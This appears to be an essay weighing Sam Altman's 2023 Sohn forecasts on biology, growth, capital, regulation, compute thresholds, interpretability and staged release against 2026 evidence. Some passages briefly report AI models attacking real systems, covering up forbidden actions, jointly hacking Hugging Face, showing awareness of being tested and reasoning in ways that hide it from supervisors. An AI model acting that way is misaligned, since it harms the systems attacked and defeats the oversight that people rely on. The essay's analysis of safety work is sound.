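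AI is advancing more slowly in biology than in mathematics because biological answers are harder to check. A computer can test a proof at almost no cost, so a model can try thousands. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biological test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but she calls the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, "still often anecdotal".

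Clinical trials are even slower. At Sohn, Collison pointed out that scientists had a COVID vaccine candidate in January 2020 and spent much of the time after that finding out whether it worked and was safe enough. He said trials offered some of the easiest gains in biomedicine, and Altman agreed "100%". Altman had already invested in TrialSpark, a company that runs trials.

Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test in people. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls only from 12 years to 8.4. Choosing better drugs to test could help more. Raising the success rate from one candidate in ten to three in ten would cut the average number of trials needed for each success from ten to about three. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* is an attempt to make better choices. Its agents analysed 55,984 past trials and found that how far a drug got and how often it caused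 harm were linked to how specific its target was to certain cell types. The project's developers say its hypotheses still need testing.

In the 2026 interview, Collison said that humanity had never cured a complex disease, one with both genetic and environmental causes, such as most cancers. The Arc Institute, which he co-founded and which has a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, hopes to do so, starting with Alzheimer's. It has also trained Evo 2, a specialised model of the kind Collison had described at Sohn, which he called the largest biology model ever trained. Altman said he had expected cures for complex diseases to take longer and now thought they might not be "that far off". In 2023 Altman could not say which kind of model would matter more, and in biology the question is still open.

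### A "massive increase" in growth

At Sohn, Collison asked how AI would change real interest rates. Altman said he tried not to make economic predictions, then said rates would "change a lot". He was bolder about economic growth, forecasting a "massive increase" in real terms, though he gave no date. He presumed economists would be able to measure the increase reasonably well.

AI's measured effect on the economy is small so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate the effect of the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which does not add to American output. Furman estimates that the buildout alone has raised GDP by about 0.3%. The accompanying stock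 market boom makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, which brings the estimated total to about 0.6%.

Furman's figures cover extra demand from companies that build data centres and from people who own shares, and most of that demand could disappear if the boom ended. The lasting growth Altman forecast would have to come from higher productivity, as workers produced more or discoveries led to better goods. Furman thinks a small productivity gain has begun, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large" and left the gain out of his estimate.

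In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far. American productivity growth has picked up, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which leaves plenty of room for later gains, and they think large and lasting effects are likely. Three and a half years after Sohn, the massive increase Altman forecast has not happened, but the forecast can't be called wrong because he gave no date.

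### The disagreement over capital

Collison suggested that the early years of such growth would need enormous amounts of capital to build the cancer-curing factories and reactors that AI had identified as the right ones. Altman said he would "take the other side of that", arguing that people allocate capital so badly that knowing exactly what to do would save money even if the right project was expensive.

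Altman asked Collison how much the world spent on cancer research. Collison estimated that the main American government funder spent $8 billion or $9 billion a year and that drug companies spent a small multiple of that. Altman's "total guess" for worldwide spending was $50 billion to $100 billion. He then imagined an AI identifying one correct project that cost $500 million a year, which would be huge for a single project. That would be 0.5% to 1% of the total, and Altman called it "a great efficiency gain".

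The arithmetic is right, but the example assumes that the AI can identify the right project before anyone has tested it. If it can only narrow the search to 20 equally promising projects at the same price, funding them all would cost $10 billion a year. That is still far less than Altman's guess, but the saving depends on the right project being among the 20, and doctors would still have to run the trials.

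Collison was right about the amount of capital. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects about $10.3 trillion of investment in American AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. That is a larger share than canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications took in their booms. Furman puts current spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year. That is enough for 1,680 of Altman's $500 million projects, and at least eight times his guess for all cancer research. In the 2026 interview, Altman said the buildout would "take a lot of money" and that OpenAI was signing 20-year agreements for power and land.

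Collison imagined that AI would identify what people should build, but companies have mostly spent the money on building AI. Investment in everything except data centres, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman, and spending on factory construction fell by 22% in the past year. Furman expects the boom to push up interest rates, which makes other projects harder to finance. Altman's narrower claim, that AI would help people to spend capital better, has hardly been tested, because AI has not yet identified a cure or a reactor for anyone to fund.

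### Two picks for 2028

Since this was an investment conference, Collison asked which company not known for AI would benefit most from it over the next five years. Altman first predicted that "some sort of investing vehicle" would use AI to become an unbelievable investor, and compared it to Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund known for trading on mathematical models. When pressed for an operating company, he chose Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, which he said had understood AI sooner than others and would transform itself "across almost every axis".

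The five years end in May 2028. Microsoft has changed how it spends its money. It is one of five companies whose combined capital spending, by Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Whether Microsoft gains more from AI than any other company depends on how much that spending earns.

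The prediction about a fund will be harder to judge, because just one success among a great many funds would make it true. If 1,000 funds each had an even chance of beating the market every year, about 31 would do it five years in a row by luck. To be convincing, a fund would need far higher returns than Altman's "crazy outperformance" strictly requires, or good evidence that AI had produced its returns.

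## Safety, regulation and the release of models

Most of what Altman said about safety at Sohn was advice to governments and researchers, which can't be judged right or wrong. He made only a few forecasts. He expected society to end up with many AIs living among people instead of one supreme system. He also thought people would consider catastrophe much less likely if researchers could reliably explain what happens inside a model. He mainly recommended a global regulator, and later backed away from part of that proposal.

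### An atomic energy agency for AI

Patrick Collison asked what the world should learn from its efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Altman warned against drawing too many lessons from any earlier technology, but thought the comparison between AI supercomputers and nuclear materials was closer than most. According to AssemblyAI's transcript, he wanted "something like an IAEA for AI" that every country would join, and he admitted how naive this sounded. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons.

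Altman's agency would have had more power than the IAEA. Developers of any system above a set threshold would have had to submit to audits, give the agency full visibility and pass safety tests before release. Each country's own regulator, not the IAEA, decides whether a reactor may open.

Altman said the easiest version to apply was a compute threshold, which covers any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers can estimate how much computation a model will need before they start training. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens of text needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold that American lawmakers later chose.

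Altman thought a capability threshold would be better than one based on computation, but harder to measure. It would cover any model that can do something dangerous, such as help make a pathogen, however little computation went into it. But testers can only look for the ability once the model exists, and they may miss it if they use the wrong prompts.

Altman also suggested a method of enforcement. Few companies make the most capable AI chips, so governments could require them to build in a monitor that reacts when a chip is communicating with more than 10,000 others. He didn't say what would happen after the monitor reacted. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, a cluster of 10,000 would take 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would need a bigger cluster, which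 would set off the monitor. But 5,000 of the same chips could reach 10^25 operations in 58 days without setting it off.

Collison raised the objection that China would never agree and that other countries would only handicap themselves. Altman replied that many people who say this confidently have never been to China or spoken to anyone who has worked on diplomacy with it. He called an agreement "super hard", but said it was worth trying because nobody wants to destroy the whole world. His reply casts doubt on the critics' expertise but gives little reason to think China would sign. His chip monitor is a better answer because it would also work on buyers who had signed nothing, as long as they depended on the same few chipmakers.

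When Collison asked about regulating synthetic biology, Altman said it was a much harder problem than regulating AI. Powerful AI takes huge amounts of energy and many chips, which inspectors can look for, while a laboratory that makes pathogens can be small. His case for enforcement therefore depended on dangerous AI continuing to need very large computers.

Thirteen days after Sohn, Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever put the proposal in writing. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that companies could first adopt the agency's likely rules voluntarily, and that individual countries could then enforce them. It intended the strict rules for systems far stronger than GPT-4. It opposed licences and audits for models below "a significant capability threshold" and compared the risks of existing systems to those of other internet technologies.

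### From licences to "disastrous"

Altman took a version of the idea to the US Senate on 16 May 2023, a week after the Sohn conference. He told a Judiciary subcommittee that a new American agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. When a senator asked where to set the threshold, he again preferred to base it on capabilities rather than computation. He also said a compute threshold might have to change as developers found more efficient algorithms.

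Lawmakers have mostly decided which models to regulate by how much computation was used to train them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, an order President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on AI companies' training data. None of these rules requires developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

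An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further than SB 53 by requiring outside audits and making developers easier to sue. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, partly because he thought smaller models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

In May 2025 Altman testified again, to the Senate Commerce Committee, and said that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. At Sohn he had wanted to make developers pass safety tests before release. The two positions are compatible if the models of 2025 were still below the threshold he had in mind, but he had never said what that threshold was. The hearing was about staying ahead of China, and in 2023 he had not accepted competition with China as a reason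 to give up on regulation.

The US government has since moved towards approving models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

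No global AI agency exists. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Even if every member agrees, the compact would create shared commitments rather than an agency with inspectors.

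### What a compute threshold misses

Altman's warning to the Senate about efficient algorithms proved important. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single training run. If so, a law that applies only above that threshold would miss some of the strongest models in the world.

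A fixed threshold becomes looser every year as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold to 10^25, but at that rate of improvement, a tenfold cut makes up for only about two years of progress.

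A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), argues that the news is very bad for proposed treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's very strongest models used more than 10^26. His reading is fair, but a regulator would still miss models that are only slightly weaker.

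Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies use huge amounts of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Monitoring all of a company's chips, as Altman's monitor might allow, would therefore reveal more than counting the operations in one training run. It would be less useful for catching a small group copying methods that others had discovered. In that respect, AI has moved closer to synthetic biology, which Altman thought was the harder case.

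OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure in November 2026. Companies would set limits based partly on pretraining loss, the average penalty a model receives for predicting text badly in the first stage of training, and agree not to go below each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss indicates a model's ability better than computation does, and engineers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

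Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Developers could also make their models' loss look worse with almost no effect on revenue, since customers do not pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and that this model would receive an enormous penalty every time a Z appeared in the test text.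 They still think a limit on loss would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing development.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on the first stage of training would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. He calls this result preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. He would combine loss with capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This approach is much closer to Altman's capability threshold, and so would be harder to write into law.

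### Looking inside the models

At Sohn, Altman said RLHF was not "the right long term solution" to AI safety. It made models easier to use, but he did not think people could rely on it. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, so it can reward an answer that only looks right. Engineers also can't tell from the ratings whether the model has learned to be honest or just to please.

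Altman wanted engineers to be able to find the exact set of artificial neurons behind a behaviour and adjust it. This is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. If researchers could get it to work reliably, he said, "everybody's P doom would go down a lot". P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

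Altman did not think enough people were working on AI safety. He thought most of those who said they were really worried about it spent their days saying so on Twitter. He urged the philanthropists in his audience to give grants to individuals and small technical groups, including students. OpenAI had a programme that turned physicists into productive AI researchers in about six months, and he was astonished by how well it worked.

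At Sohn, Altman said that OpenAI was moving far more technical people into safety work. Its most prominent effort of that kind was the Superalignment team, which it set up two months later under Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

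Interpretability researchers elsewhere made progress. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that a model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words again. An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of patterns and tries to rebuild each list by adding together only a few of them. Researchers can then see which text triggers a pattern, name it, and turn it up or down. In May 2024 Anthropic turned up a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began mentioning the bridge in almost every answer. Altman had described this sort of adjustment, but finding every part of a model that affects whether it will deceive someone is much harder.

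Two leading interpretability teams have since stepped back from the hope of explaining everything. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's researchers had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems they could solve more directly. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

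The change came partly because models have become harder to supervise from the outside. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its writing reveals less. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led them to do so.

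Anthropic's newer tools are autoencoders that translate a model's activations into ordinary text, then rebuild the activations from that text. If the text is enough to rebuild them, it must contain much of the same information, though a reader could still misunderstand it. These tools already support some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

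Altman's forecast about P(doom) remains untested because interpretability does not yet work reliably. He was right that interpretability would still be needed despite RLHF. The precise control he hoped for looks further off than catching a model as it misbehaves.

### Releasing models in stages

Altman said at Sohn that most people imagined a future with a single superintelligence "floating in the sky". He expected a society with many AIs, a little like C-3PO in *Star Wars*, and found this less frightening. By late 2026 several companies were selling capable agents and anyone could download strong open models, so the forecast looks good so far. But having many AIs brings its own dangers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, and the independent evaluator METR investigated the incident.

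Altman said little at Sohn about how OpenAI would release its models. He believed OpenAI should combine a platform for other companies with a "killer app" of its own, because each would improve the other, and he ranked research above both. He also expected closed models to stay a couple of years ahead of open ones, and welcomed this because it would give people more time to deal with "some of the scarier things". The lead has turned out to be months, so it has given them much less time.

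OpenAI had explained its policy more fully that February, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company would release successively stronger models so that people could adapt while the stakes were still fairly low, and so that it could learn from its mistakes before a single mistake could be disastrous. It later called this iterative deployment. It had done something similar in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages. According to The Decoder, OpenAI went ahead with the later stages because the harm it had feared did not occur and competitors were releasing similar models.

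The February post also argued that it was safest for powerful AI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. The passage in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* gives one reason as a smaller "compute overhang", the stock of chips that a sudden discovery could put to work all at once. An early start would leave less time for that stock to grow, but OpenAI has since helped it grow very quickly.

Critics answered that public release was speeding up all AI developers. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and Google announced its rival, Bard, less than ten weeks later. Investors put large sums into competing companies, which critics said left safety researchers less time before dangerous systems arrived. Some pointed out that Anthropic had used a similar chatbot for research without releasing it. On this view, gradual introduction helps people adapt to each model but makes the next one arrive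 sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* also sets out the opposing argument that people can prepare better when they have real systems to study.

OpenAI's own policy had allowed for the critics' point. The company said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of release, such as "accelerating an unsafe race", began to outweigh the benefits. The policy did not specify how anyone would know that this had happened.

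In the 2026 interview Altman called iterative deployment the most controversial decision in OpenAI's history. According to Stripe's transcript, people had told him that releasing ChatGPT would be "insanely dangerous" and that a small group of safety experts should keep such systems to themselves. He thought this would concentrate power in very few hands, and he considered his push to make the technology widely available his biggest contribution. His argument is a good answer to anyone who wanted to keep AI from the public permanently, but it does not address the narrower objection that OpenAI could have released its models more slowly, as it did when it held back GPT-4 for about eight months.

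There is a little evidence that gradual release has gone well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents in September than in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. This comparison covers only three months and one kind of harm. The public still sees the strongest models late. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model.

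Some companies have started to shelve or delay models over safety concerns. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. At the end of that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

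OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) also announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would each examine an agreed part of the company's work from inside. They can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. Such limits can matter a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. At Sohn, Altman had wanted inspectors to have full visibility and the power to stop a release. The assessors at OpenAI have some of that access, but the company still decides what to release.
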